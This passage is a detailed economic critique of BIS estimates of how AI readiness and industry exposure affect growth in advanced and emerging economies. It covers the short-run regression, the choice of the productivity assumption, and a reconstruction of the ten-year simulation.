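The formula does not include a country's own AIPI score. It applies the same rise in readiness to every country, so the effects differ only because their industries do. An effect of 0.6 points means that a country's average exposure is 0.19 above Cambodia's, and an effect of 0.45 points means that it is 0.14 above, on a scale where industries range from about 5.2 to 6.4. The gap of 0.15 points between advanced and emerging economies therefore comes from a difference of less than 0.05 in average exposure.

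The ranking of countries supports this. In the February annex, Gambacorta and colleagues estimate a larger effect for Brazil than for Korea, and a much larger one than for China, although Korea and China are both readier for AI on the IMF's index. Norway comes last among the advanced economies they name. In their policy brief, Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues also explain the extremes by industry, attributing the high figures for Luxembourg, Hong Kong and Singapore to finance and Norway's low figure to energy.

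In the annex to the July 2026 bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues write that the stronger effects in advanced economies are "largely due to their sectoral composition". Given the published method, they could have written "entirely". Other BIS accounts give readiness a larger role. The summary by Gambacorta and colleagues on the bank's website gives low readiness as a second reason why many emerging economies gain less. Hernández de Cos (2026), in *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, a speech given in Mumbai as head of the BIS, cited the working paper and named both causes. The regression offers some support for that view, but the figures of 0.6 and 0.45 do not include any effect of the readiness gap.

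The estimates also describe the effect of a hypothetical improvement in readiness, not the arrival of AI. A rise of one standard deviation would take the median emerging economy from 0.54 to about 0.66 on the AIPI. In the main text of the February bulletin, Gambacorta and colleagues correctly refer to "a standardised increase in the AIPI", but the heading of the graph in the annex calls the result the "short-term growth impact of AI". Someone who reads only the heading could conclude that AI is already adding 0.6 points to growth in rich countries. Better schools and networks would not close the gap of 0.15 points in this calculation, because the gap does not depend on how ready each country is.

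Giving each country its own readiness score would make the result depend on an assumption, because the regression can't estimate how much readiness helps the least exposed industries. For two economies with average exposure of 6.0 and readiness one and a half standard deviations apart, the readier one grows about 1.4 points faster if AI does nothing for an industry at the 10th percentile of exposure. If AI does nothing for farming, which has an exposure of 5.2, but helps every industry above it, the advantage is over 3.5 points. Giving every country the same rise and measuring from Cambodia avoids this problem but leaves out the readiness gap.

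The coefficient's 95% confidence interval would put the gap between the groups anywhere from about 0.02 to 0.28 points, even if the exposure scores were perfect. The gap also comes from one year's data, so multiplying it by ten would not be a valid check on the bulletin's ten-year projection.

The working paper gives an average of about 0.4 for emerging economies, not 0.45. The higher figure excludes Bangladesh, Cambodia, Kyrgyzstan and Nepal, which the bulletin's annex shows separately as developing economies. Cambodia's effect is zero by definition, and if the other three are also near the bottom of the range, excluding these four countries explains the difference.

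### Why the estimates fell in July 2026

Five months after the February bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues published new averages by the same method. Both were lower.

| | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 0.61 (29 economies) | 0.42 (33 economies) |
| Emerging economies, without the four developing ones | 0.45 (23 economies) | 0.24 (19 economies) |
| Gap | 0.16 | 0.18 |
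| Average of all 52 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Part of the change comes from the new country groups that the BIS adopted in January. The February annex lists Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong and Czechia as emerging, and the July annex lists them as advanced. The July annex still lists Bulgaria as emerging, although the new classification makes it advanced. Moving Hong Kong and Singapore takes two of the highest figures out of the emerging average. If the four economies had averaged 0.7 in February, a hypothetical but plausible figure, regrouping alone would have lowered the emerging average to about 0.40 and raised the advanced one to 0.62.

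Regrouping the economies cannot change the average for all 52, which fell by about a third, so the estimates themselves must have changed. Aldasoro and colleagues do not explain why in their bulletin, which still cites the December working paper as its source.

A coefficient of about 2.1 instead of 3.14 would produce such a fall. That value is well inside the original confidence interval but below every coefficient on exposure and readiness in the working paper, the lowest of which is 2.525. The authors would therefore have had to re-estimate the regression, perhaps on revised data, rather than just switch to another published version.

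A change in the figures for Cambodia could have the same effect. Every other country's estimated effect is measured relative to Cambodia's, so if new data raised Cambodia's average exposure by 0.06, all the others would fall by almost 0.2 points. The July annex describes Cambodia as the country with the lowest AIPI score, whereas the working paper gives Nepal the lowest, at 0.35. The annex's label looks like a mistake, since the method requires the baseline to be the country with the lowest estimated effect. The published averages are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

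The gap between the groups is safer to use than the levels, because it does not depend on Cambodia and barely changed between the two versions. The average for emerging economies fell from 74% of the advanced average to 57%, but that ratio changes whenever the starting point does.

### Whether AI caused the pattern

The country effects in the regression absorb anything that raises growth equally across an economy. If AI had added 1% to every industry in Denmark, the regression would have shown no effect. It could also show a large effect in a country whose total output had not grown, for example if banks and software firms expanded by hiring workers away from builders and hauliers. The regression would measure the gap between these industries, but not how much of it was new output.

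Adding up the industry effects into a national figure assumes that none of the gain in exposed industries came at the expense of others. Gambacorta and colleagues acknowledge a related limit at the end of the working paper, saying that turning their results into productivity gains or long-run projections would require a model that includes demand and spillovers between industries.

Timing is a more serious problem, because the regression compares output in 2023 with output in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT only on 30 November 2022. To show that adoption was already fast, the working paper cites a McKinsey survey from April 2023. A third of corporate respondents said their organisation regularly used generative AI in at least one business function, which could mean just one marketing team using ChatGPT.

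Official American figures are far lower. In the autumn of 2023, 3.8% of businesses, and 13.8% of those in the information sector, used AI to produce goods and services, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time*, which uses the same survey, reports that the rate rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 5.4% in February 2024.

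With so few firms using AI, its effect on each would have had to be very large to produce this result. The fitted equation gives highly exposed industries an advantage of nearly 3 points in the median advanced economy. To account for that, AI would have had to raise the total output of each firm using it by about 20% within the year at the information sector's rate of use, or by almost 80% at the average rate. Large firms use AI more, so the firms using it accounted for a larger share of output than their number suggests, and some employees were surely using chatbots without their employer counting it. Even so, gains of 20% or more are typical of experiments on particular tasks, such as writing code, rather than of a firm's total output.

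The recovery from the pandemic is a more likely cause. The industry effects would remove a recovery that was equally strong in every country, but this one was uneven. China lifted its Covid restrictions only at the end of 2022, and travel returned late in much of Asia. Eighteen of the 27 emerging economies in the sample are in Asia or the Pacific. Hotels, restaurants and transport have low exposure to AI, so a late rebound in these industries would make growth in the more exposed ones look slow by comparison in less ready countries. The difference would then appear in the regression as an effect of readiness.

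Other events in 2023 could have pushed the result in the same direction. Higher interest rates held back construction in many advanced economies, and expensive energy held back manufacturing in Europe. Both industries are in the lower half of the exposure ranking.

The original finance study had a similar problem. Fisman and Love (2003), in *Financial Dependence and Growth Revisited*, suspected that the industries needing outside money were those with good prospects worldwide, and that countries with developed financial markets were better at taking advantage of those prospects. They measured prospects by American industry growth and combined it with financial development in the same regression, using data on 37 industries in 42 countries. American growth remained statistically significant, but the need for outside money did not.

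They also found that the original result was sensitive to extreme growth rates. When they reduced the influence of these rates and accounted for the tendency of countries with similar incomes to grow in similar industries, the need for outside money again had no significant effect. The BIS regression is open to the same objection, since readiness rises with income and rich countries may have been growing in finance and information services anyway. Similarly, Murugan found in data on AI use that a country's exposure adds essentially nothing to the prediction once the regression includes the share of white-collar workers and income per person.

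The working paper includes none of these checks. Someone rebuilding the estimate could add American industry growth combined with readiness, and exposure combined with income per person, and see whether the coefficient stays about the same. Running the regression on growth from 2018 to 2019 would be even more informative. Generative AI cannot have affected growth in that period, so a coefficient near 3 would mean that the method is picking up something other than the effect of AI.

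The evidence for the mechanism is better than the evidence for the 2023 result. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) uses data on workers in 35 European countries and finds that, in every country, people in more exposed occupations are more likely to use generative AI at work. The strength of the link varies about ninefold, from around 0.02 in Romania and Portugal to 0.16 in Norway. So exposure leads to much more use in some countries than in others, as the BIS hypothesis requires. This makes it plausible that a regression on later years would find a real effect, although greater use would still have to translate into growth.

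### American scores as a benchmark

Like the BIS economists, Rajan and Zingales applied American industry scores to every country. They argued that if these scores are a noisy measure of industries elsewhere, the noise should pull the estimate towards zero, making a positive result more convincing.

Ciccone and Papaioannou show that this holds only if the size of the error is unrelated to a country's other characteristics. If countries that resemble the United States technologically also resemble it in other ways, the estimate can be too large or, in their words, "entirely spurious". They criticize the method in general, listing almost 90 applications of it, and illustrate the problem with a study of institutions and trade.

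The same argument applies to AI. Suppose that AI exposure raises growth by the same amount everywhere, regardless of readiness. In countries like Denmark, where people do much the same tasks as Americans in the same jobs, the American exposure scores are accurate, and the data show exposed industries growing faster. In countries like Nepal, where the tasks differ more, the scores are poor and the link between exposure and growth looks weak. A regression would then show exposed industries doing better in readier countries, and readiness would appear to be the reason, even though the difference came from how well exposure was measured.

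The errors do seem to follow this pattern. Lewandowski and colleagues found that American scores overstate exposure most in poorer countries, so the scores are likely to be least accurate where readiness is lowest. Ciccone and Papaioannou warn of inflated results under this condition.

Measurement error of this kind probably isn't the whole explanation. It would weaken the link between exposure and growth in less ready countries, but in the fitted equation the link is negative for readiness scores below about 0.53. At Nepal's score, the highly exposed industry grows almost 3 points more slowly than the less exposed one. Some of that gap may come from assuming the relationship is linear, and some from the late return of travel.

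Ciccone and Papaioannou propose an alternative estimator that allows industries to be more alike in some pairs of countries than in others. A simpler check would be to rerun the regression on only the 29 advanced economies, where American scores fit better and readiness still ranges from 0.58 to 0.78. The estimate would be even less precise with so few countries, but a coefficient close to zero would suggest that the result depends on comparing rich countries with poor ones.

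## Choosing how much AI raises productivity

The BIS projection assumes that AI adds 0.5% a year to American TFP, which is near the middle of the published estimates. For most of those estimates, economists multiply the time or money AI saves on individual tasks by the share of the economy's work they expect it to affect. Experiments have measured the savings fairly well, but the share is mostly a forecast. Differences in that share explain most of the gap between the lowest estimate, about 0.07% a year, and the others in the bulletin, which range from 0.3% to 0.9%.

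### What the task experiments measured

In the February bulletin, Gambacorta and colleagues put the gains on single tasks at 10 to 65%, with strong results in coding, consulting and professional writing. *AI Paradox* (2026), a Bank of Canada paper, gives a similar range of 15 to 60%.

Two of the experiments matter most because the lowest economy-wide estimate uses them directly. In the first, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations, such as a press release or a short report, and offered a randomly chosen half access to ChatGPT. *AI and the euro area economy* (Lane, 2026), a speech by a member of the European Central Bank's executive board, reports that ChatGPT cut the time by 40% and raised the quality of the writing by 18%, and that the weaker writers gained most. Random assignment makes this strong evidence about these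 tasks, but they were short and self-contained and required no knowledge of a particular employer or client.

In the second experiment, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 customer support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant suggested replies during conversations with customers. The researchers compared agents who had it with agents still waiting for it and found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. New agents gained far more, and the most experienced gained little.

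Some of the largest gains are in coding. In September 2023 the Chinese company Ant Group introduced an AI coding assistant, CodeFuse, to some of its programmers without telling other teams. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) compared programmers who used CodeFuse with similar ones on the other teams. The users produced over 50% more code, though the gain was statistically significant only for junior staff. This is weaker evidence than a randomized trial would give, because programmers eager to use the tool may have been improving faster anyway. The study was called a "field experiment" in its 2024 title but is called a "quasi experiment" in the version forthcoming in a journal.

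In at least one randomised trial, AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower when working on their own open-source projects (cited in Frey, 2026, *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*). They lost the time to writing prompts, waiting, and checking and correcting the output. The tools dated from early 2025 and are well behind those of late 2026. Still, the trial is a reminder that the tasks best suited to experiments, which are short and have easily checked results, also suit AI.

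Percentages from different experiments are not always comparable, because some measure time saved and others measure extra output. A writer who needs 40% less time can finish 67% more documents per hour, while an agent who solves 15% more problems per hour needs only 13% less time for each. The bulletin's range of 10 to 65% mixes both measures. Anyone using these results in a formula should first convert them all into savings of time or cost.

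### The aggregation rule and the lowest estimate

To go from tasks to the whole economy, economists use a result known as Hulten's theorem:

$$\text{TFP gain}\approx\text{share of tasks affected}\times\text{average cost saving}$$

If an activity makes up 5% of the economy and its cost falls by 10%, the economy can produce what it did before with 0.5% fewer resources and use the resources saved to produce something else. *AI Economics* (2026), a blog post comparing two teams' estimates, splits this calculation into four factors: the share of tasks AI can do, the fraction of those tasks where using it is feasible, labour's share of costs, and the productivity gain per task.

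Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used these inputs in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, published in 2025:

- AI can affect 19.9% of tasks in the American economy, weighted by what employers pay for them.
- Within ten years, firms will find AI profitable for 23% of those tasks.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task, the average of 40% from the writing experiment and 14% from an early version of the customer support study.
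- Labour makes up about 53.5% of the cost of the tasks, so the saving in total cost is 14.4%.

Multiplying them gives

$$0.199\times0.23\times0.27\times0.535\approx0.0066$$

Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise TFP by 0.66% over the decade, or just under 0.07% a year. He argued that the true figure is probably below 0.53% over the decade, because tasks where success depends on context and is difficult to define are harder for AI to learn.

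The result is so small because the first two inputs imply that AI affects only 4.6% of the economy's work after ten years. The 23% is the weakest number in the calculation. It comes from a study of when firms would profit from building computer vision systems for visual inspection. But a firm that wants help with writing or coding can subscribe to a general-purpose model instead of building a system.

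### What takes other estimates to between 0.3 and 0.9

Gambacorta and colleagues contrast Acemoglu's figure with three estimates of 0.3 to 0.9 points a year, and attribute part of the difference to higher exposure of industries to AI. The table shows how much each input matters, starting from Acemoglu's numbers and keeping his labour share throughout. European Central Bank (ECB) staff used the 50% exposure, 40% adoption and 40% cost saving in the scenarios Lane presented. The higher values in the last two rows are illustrative.

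| Tasks AI can affect | Share of them where firms use it | Labour cost saved | TFP gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19.9% | 23% | 27% | 0.07 |
| 50% | 23% | 27% | 0.17 |
| 50% | 40% | 27% | 0.29 |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 60% | 40% | 0.64 |
| 60% | 70% | 40% | 0.90 |

Exposure and adoption affect the result most. Raising them to 50% and 40% multiplies it by more than four, while using the better of two experimental results instead of their average multiplies it by only one and a half. By the same rule, a gain of 0.5% a year requires people to use AI for about 23% of all work after ten years, five times Acemoglu's share, with a labour saving of 40% wherever they use it.

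In the ECB's slow scenario, 40% of employees use AI after ten years and AI affects 40 to 50% of GDP, but TFP rises by only around 0.2 points a year. The table's formula gives 0.34 to 0.43 points for the same inputs, so the ECB staff must have reduced the gain further. One reason to do so is that employees who use AI won't use it for every task where it could help.

Published figures also differ because some are for TFP and others are for labour productivity (output per hour or per worker). Labour productivity rises by more because higher TFP encourages firms to invest, which gives each worker more capital. With a labour share of 60%, a lasting TFP gain of 0.5% a year raises labour productivity by about 0.8% a year. The top of the bulletin's range, 0.9, seems to be a labour productivity figure. The OECD's 2024 paper *Miracle or myth?*, one of the three sources for the range, put the gain at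 0.25 to 0.6 points for TFP and 0.4 to 0.9 for labour productivity. Lane's survey of the literature gives TFP gains of 0.68 points, the median from Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, and 0.29 points for the euro area, from Antonin Bergeaud. Goldman Sachs's March 2023 figure of 1.5 points is for labour productivity and would be about 0.9 for TFP.

In the annex to the July 2026 bulletin, Aldasoro and colleagues plot six estimates with a median of 0.48, close to the assumed 0.5. But the six are not independent. Two come from overlapping teams at the OECD, several use the same rule, and they draw on the same small group of experiments. Four are for the United States, one for the G7 countries and one for the euro area. The median is therefore a fair benchmark for the United States, which is how the projection uses it, but it can't be used to check the gains assigned to emerging economies.

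### What can shrink the gains on the way up

The aggregation rule assumes that each activity keeps its share of the economy. The economist William Baumol argued in 1967 that these shares change when productivity grows faster in some activities than in others. The fast-improving activities become cheap, and workers move to the slow ones, which come to make up most of the economy's costs.

Suppose that activities making up 40% of costs become 2% more productive every year, the other 60% don't improve, and people keep consuming the two in fixed proportions. In the first year, productivity in the economy rises by 0.8%. After ten years, the improving activities account for 35% of costs, so the same 2% improvement adds 0.7%. This contribution shrinks slowly because the yearly improvement is small. If productivity in the first group rose tenfold, its share of costs would fall to about 6%, and total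 output would be only 56% higher. Even if output from those activities were free and unlimited, total output would rise by no more than 67%, because the rest of the economy would still need as many workers per unit of output.

Misallocation of capital and labour can also shrink the gains from AI. If credit, land or permits go to well-connected firms instead of productive ones, the firms that use AI best can't expand, so their gains add less to the economy's overall productivity. Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, whom the bulletin cites, estimated in 2009 that manufacturing TFP would have been 30 to 50% higher in China and 40 to 60% higher in India if capital and labour had been allocated as well as in the United States. Misallocation could therefore widen the gap between rich and emerging economies, and the readiness index captures it only indirectly, through indicators such as government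 effectiveness.

Firms may also take years to reorganise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a "productivity J-curve", in which a company adopting a general-purpose technology first spends time and money on training, data and new procedures, which lowers measured productivity, and benefits later. Evidence on adoption in 2025 fits the early part of this curve. Lane reports that two-thirds of 5,000 euro area firms in an ECB survey had employees using AI, but only 7% used it significantly. Nam, an economist at the Bank of Korea, found no statistically significant effect on productivity up to five years after firms adopted AI. Those firms increased research spending and entered new lines of business at first, but this acceleration faded within two to three years. A five-year window begins before ChatGPT's release, so the result is a better guide to how firms reorganise than to what current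 AI can do.

### What firms and workers reported in 2026

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives reported that it had no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. Executives who used AI themselves did so for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

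The same survey's forecasts are less discouraging. On average the executives expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or nearly 0.5% a year, and American executives expect 2.25%, or about 0.75% a year. Only part of the 1.4% gain in labour productivity would come from extra output, because the executives expect output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%. The BIS simulation holds total employment constant, so workers who leave one firm are assumed to produce something elsewhere. If they stayed out of work, the executives' forecast would add less than 0.3% a year to output.

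Workers report that AI saves them time, but their employers may not notice. *AI 도입은 생산성을 높이는가?* ("Does AI adoption raise productivity?"), a Bank of Korea note by Suh, Oh and Yoon published on 8 June 2026, uses a survey of 5,512 employed Koreans from May and June 2025. Of these workers, 51.8% used generative AI at work, and it cut their working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. If they had put all that time into production, productivity would have been about 1.0% higher. The aggregation rule gives the same result, because 51.8% of workers saving 3.8% of their time comes to 2% of all hours, and labour accounts for roughly half of costs.

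However, the time saved did not turn into more output. The correlation between the share of time a worker saved and the increase in the amount of work they handled was 0.00, and it stayed close to zero when Suh and colleagues controlled for occupation, age, income and other characteristics. The exceptions were the self-employed, professionals and heavy users of AI. For each percentage point of time saved, the self-employed increased their workload by one point more than employees did. The self-employed keep what they earn from extra work and can rearrange their day, whereas an employee who finishes a report early may still have to wait for a manager to approve it, and may have no reason to ask for another.

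Workers' estimates of how much work they handle are rough, and noisy answers push a correlation towards zero. But the industry data for Korea also show no gain. After ChatGPT's release, industries that used more AI had slightly slower productivity growth relative to their earlier trend, with a correlation of −0.10. Suh and colleagues note that other researchers found that US industries using more AI tended to have faster productivity growth.

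The ECB's survey of workers points to larger savings. According to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), the share of euro area workers using AI rose from 26% in 2024 to 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, and the median user saves three hours a week, or 7.7% of working time. Since 48.8% of workers both use AI and save time with it, the saving across the economy is about 3.8% of hours. (The Korean figure, also 3.8%, is for users alone, so the euro area's saving is nearly twice as large.)

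These savings can be used to judge the BIS assumption. With Acemoglu's labour share, a TFP gain of 5% over ten years requires AI to save about 9% of all working hours and workers to use that time as productively as the rest. Euro area workers already report saving about two-fifths as much time. The saving per user is still far below what the larger estimates imply. If AI can help with half of a person's work and cuts the time that work takes by 40%, a user should save 20% of their hours, but the surveys find 4 to 8%. Users turn to AI on average three days a week, often for searching and editing, so they are not yet using it for everything it could do.

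On 4 December 2026 the ECB's vice-president, Boris Vujčić, said that fast, widespread use of AI could raise the euro area's annual productivity growth by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points for ten years, and that slower uptake would roughly halve the gain (Stanciuc 2026, *ECB’s Boris Vujčić says fast AI adoption could lift euro area productivity*). Lane had given the same range in March. So far, AI use is following the ECB's fast scenario, which assumes rapid early growth and then smaller increases each year. If productivity gains depended only on use, 0.3 to 0.4 would be the better estimate for Europe. The Korean results are the main reason to doubt it, because most workers there used AI and saved time without producing more.

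Lane also cites a study of European firms in which adopting AI raised productivity by 4% with no loss of jobs. The gain came from capital deepening, meaning more equipment and software per worker, so it is not a TFP gain. Counting it as one in a model that already lets firms invest would count the same benefit twice.

### Why the number could be much higher

The experiments behind these estimates mostly tested AI systems from 2023, which answered questions or suggested the next line of code. AI improved very quickly in 2026, and agents now carry out long pieces of work with little supervision. Some forecasters expect AI to match top experts in most fields within a few years. An estimate that fixes exposure and savings at 2023 levels leaves out both this progress and any that follows. Better AI would raise each input to the aggregation rule, because it could do more tasks, save more on each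 and require less checking.

If AI could do 60% of work, and firms used it for 80% of that work and saved 80% of the labour cost there, the rule would give a gain of about 20% over ten years, or around 2% a year. These inputs are hypothetical, but they still assume that AI can't do 40% of work. The rule is also unreliable for gains this large, because it is an approximation for small changes.

A second omission is AI's effect on research. *contra acemoglu on ai*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Acemoglu's paper sets aside AI's most important channels, and that merely making research more reliant on computing power could double the rate of productivity growth. Faster research can raise growth for as long as the discoveries continue, whereas cheaper office work raises the level of output once. Gambacorta and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in one sentence of the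 bulletin, citing work in which AI continuously triggers innovation, but their simulation fixes the gain in advance.

The main economic argument against very high estimates is Baumol's, which Lane describes as the "weakest link" constraint. If some tasks stay hard to automate, they hold back everything that depends on them. This is a much stronger argument against explosive growth than for an assumption of 0.5%. In the earlier example, where 60% of the economy did not improve, a tenfold gain in the rest still raised output by 56%, equivalent to about 4.6% a year for a decade.

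Weak demand could be another limit. *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper published in October, argues that very large-scale automation would raise the share of output going to investment and shrink the consumer market. AI companies depend on that market for their returns, so their incentive to keep innovating could weaken just as the technology became most productive. This effect would matter little if AI raised productivity by 0.5% a year. At several times that rate, a projection that treats AI only as an increase in supply could overstate growth in both rich and emerging countries.

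Surveys from 2026 support a figure of 0.2 to 0.5% a year for AI as people were then using it, but the pace of technical progress that year makes a figure above 1% quite plausible over a full decade. The 0.5% assumption therefore works better as a central case for 2023-era tools than as a forecast. Anyone rebuilding the projection should run it at 0.2, 0.5 and 2% a year, since the gap between the two groups of countries grows roughly in proportion to the assumed productivity gain.

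## Simulating the gap over a decade

The figure of more than 2 percentage points comes from a simulation of 70 countries by Giulio Cornelli, Leonardo Gambacorta, Dan Rees and Frank Smets, who have not released the paper that describes it. The models they probably used are public, and simple arithmetic based on them gives a similar figure if each country's productivity gain is proportional to its AI readiness. The other published result, a gap of less than 1 point if differences in readiness halve, is harder to reproduce.

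### What is public and what is inference

The paper was still unpublished in June 2026, and Giulio Cornelli's online bibliography on RePEc did not list it in early October. The February bulletin and its annex are therefore the only public account of the simulation. They give the number of countries (23 advanced and 47 emerging and developing), the size and duration of the productivity gain, the source of the exposure scores and the assumption that everyone foresees the gain, but no equations.

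Two earlier BIS papers describe models that could produce such results. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* (Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) simulates a ten-year boost from AI to each industry in the United States. *The BIS multisector model* (Burgert, Cornelli and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the same core model that covers 84 economies, and its code has been released. Gambacorta and Rees worked on the first paper, and Cornelli and Rees worked on the second. The newer model has 16 to 20 industries, and the bulletin's annex reports long-run results for 18. Cornelli and colleagues very likely put the 2024 treatment of AI into the 2025 model, but this and everything that depends on it are inferences.

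If they did, the simulation would not link countries through trade, because Burgert and colleagues assume a closed economy, in which government purchases stand in for all outside demand, including exports. It would consist of 70 separate national calculations, so progress in the United States would not make software cheaper in Vietnam or raise demand for Malaysian chips. The bulletin is consistent with this reading, because Gambacorta and colleagues mention trade only after presenting their results, as something that could change them. For evidence, they cite *AI meets trade* (2026), an OECD paper by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues whose model does connect countries.

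### From the American gain to 70 national ones

The calculation starts with the United States, where AI raises TFP by 0.5% a year for ten years. In the 2024 model, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues use exposure scores to divide such a gain among industries, on the condition that the industry gains add up to the chosen total. The simplest way to extend this to other countries is to multiply each industry's gain by the country's readiness relative to the United States:

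$$a_{cj}=\kappa\,E_j\,\frac{R_c}{R_{US}}$$

Here $a_{cj}$ is the yearly TFP gain in industry $j$ of country $c$, $E_j$ is the industry's exposure score and $R_c$ is the country's AIPI score. The constant $\kappa$ scales the American total to 0.5%. The readiness ratio is a guess at Cornelli and colleagues' method. It fits the bulletin's second scenario, which measures readiness gaps from the American level, but other formulas would also fit.

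Industry gains can average less than 0.5% and still produce that total. In the model by Burgert and colleagues, productivity raises an industry's gross output, which includes the value of what it bought from other industries. A bakery benefits from its own improvement and from cheaper flour, so gains accumulate along the chain of production. American industries had a gross output of $36.9 trillion in 2019 and value added of $20.8 trillion. A 1% productivity gain in every industry would therefore raise GDP by about 1.8%, and a gain of 0.28% a year in each would be enough to raise it by 0.5% a year.

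Exposure makes little difference to the size of each industry's gain. In their slides, Aldasoro, Doerr and colleagues note that their baseline has "little variation across sectors". This suggests they kept the exposure scores on the original scale, where farming has about 5.2 and finance about 6.4, instead of resetting the lowest score to zero. On the original scale, finance's gain would be only about 23% larger than farming's.

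### How investment and purchases enlarge the gain

Higher productivity raises output directly, and again through investment. Machines and buildings become more profitable, so firms add more of them until the return falls back to its old level. If total employment stays the same, the long-run effect is roughly

$$\text{GDP gain}\approx\frac{\text{TFP gain}}{\text{labour's share of value added}}$$

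Wages made up 58% of American value added ($12.0 trillion of $20.8 trillion). A TFP gain of 0.5% a year comes to about 5% after ten years. Dividing that by the wage share and allowing for compounding gives a long-run rise in GDP of about 9%, which is plausible given the bulletin's graph, whose scale ends at 10%.

Firms that hardly use AI also gain, because they buy from industries that do use it. American manufacturers spend about 21 cents on services for every dollar of output. If AI made services 5% cheaper, a factory's costs would fall by about 1% even if the factory itself used no AI. *The impact of artificial intelligence on output and inflation* finds that an industry's own exposure has "surprisingly little impact" on its long-term results, and that total demand, relative prices and input costs matter much more. It also reports that the same aggregate productivity gain raises output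 twice as much when it occurs in industries that make consumer goods as in those that make investment goods.

### The two scenarios

In the first scenario, every country stays as far behind the United States in AI readiness as it was in 2023, and advanced economies gain more than 2 points on emerging ones. In the second, every country's gap with the United States halves, and advanced economies gain less than 1 point on emerging ones.

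The AIPI scores are enough for a rough test of the first result. The United States scores 0.77 and the median advanced economy 0.71. The median emerging economy in the BIS's short-run sample scores 0.54, but the long-run simulation covers more developing countries, so 0.50, the average Cerutti and colleagues use for their two groups of emerging markets, is probably closer. If gains are proportional to readiness, AI raises TFP by 0.46% a year in advanced economies and 0.32% in emerging ones. The long-run increases in GDP are then 8.3% and 5.8%, a difference of 2.5 points. With a score of 0.54 for emerging economies, the difference is 2.0 points. Differences in readiness can therefore produce the headline figure even without differences in industry mix.

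These are long-run differences, and investment takes time. After ten years, the direct effect of productivity would put advanced economies 1.4 points ahead. Their full lead would be between 1.4 and 2.5 points, depending on how much of the extra investment had already happened. The lead in the BIS simulation could well pass 2 points only in the second decade.

The spread within each group is large. The bulletin's graph plots the mean, the median and the range of the middle half of countries, but the text gives no numbers for the spread. The readiness formula gives an idea of it:

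| Country | AIPI score | Long-run rise in GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Nepal | 0.35 | 4.0% |
| India | 0.49 | 5.7% |
| China | 0.63 | 7.3% |
| United States | 0.77 | 9.0% |
| Singapore | 0.80 | 9.4% |

The BIS classed both Nepal and Singapore as emerging economies in its short-run sample, but the difference between them is more than twice the average gap between rich and emerging economies.

The averages also seem to count every country equally, so China has no more influence on the result than Nepal would. Weighting by GDP would raise the average readiness of both groups, because the United States and China have such large economies. If the weighted averages were 0.75 and 0.60, which are plausible illustrative values, the gap would be 1.8 points. Equal weighting is better for judging how a typical emerging country would fare, and GDP weighting is better for judging how the emerging world's share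 of global output would change.

### Why halving the readiness gap removes more than half the difference

Halving every country's gap in AI readiness with the United States also halves the gap between any two countries. An advanced economy would move from 0.71 to 0.74 and an emerging one from 0.50 to 0.635, narrowing the difference between them from 0.21 to 0.105. If GDP gains depended only on readiness and were proportional to it, the GDP gap would also halve, from more than 2 points to more than 1, but the published figure is less than 1.

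Industry mix should make the mismatch worse. Better schools and faster networks do not shift an economy from farming to banking, so any part of the gap that comes from industry mix should remain after readiness improves. The next table shows long-run gaps from the readiness formula, with scores of 0.71 and 0.50, under four assumptions about industry mix.

| Effect of industry mix on emerging economies' TFP gain | Readiness gap persists | Readiness gap halves |
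|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 points | 1.3 points |
| 2% smaller gain | 2.6 | 1.4 |
| 15% smaller gain | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 6% larger gain | 2.2 | 0.8 |

The 2% and 15% are the differences in exposure between the two made-up economies compared earlier. The 2% comes from the original scores, and the 15% from scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Only the last row reproduces both published results, and it requires industry mix to favour emerging economies.

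The model's structure gives a reason to expect this. Manufacturers buy much more from other industries than service firms do. In the American data, gross output is 2.4 times value added in manufacturing and 1.7 times in services, so the same productivity gain adds more to GDP where manufacturing is a larger share of the economy. Suppose an emerging economy gets 25% of its value added from manufacturing, 55% from services and 20% from farming, construction, mining and utilities. With American purchasing patterns, a 1% productivity gain in every industry would raise its GDP by 1.92%, compared with 1.77% in the United States. This 8% advantage falls to 6% after adjusting for lower exposure. Manufacturing also uses more capital (wages are half of its value added, against 59% in services), which would strengthen the investment effect.

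So readiness could account for more than the whole gap in the long-run simulation, with industry mix offsetting some of it. This explanation fits poorly with the bulletin, in which Gambacorta and colleagues present industry mix as a disadvantage for emerging economies and attribute only "a large part" of the differences to readiness. It would also mean that industry mix narrows the gap in the paper's long-run simulation but widens it in the short-run estimates, where the gap comes largely from the advanced economies' more exposed industries.

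Another possibility is that readiness has diminishing returns. If gains rose with the square root of the AIPI score, countries far behind would benefit most from each extra point, and slightly less than half the gap would remain in the second scenario. But the gap in the first scenario would then be only about 1.4 points, which is too small. The mismatch could also simply come from reading the two figures from the graph at different quarters. The switch in the text from "EMEs" to "EMDEs" is not the cause, because both results come from the same 47 countries.

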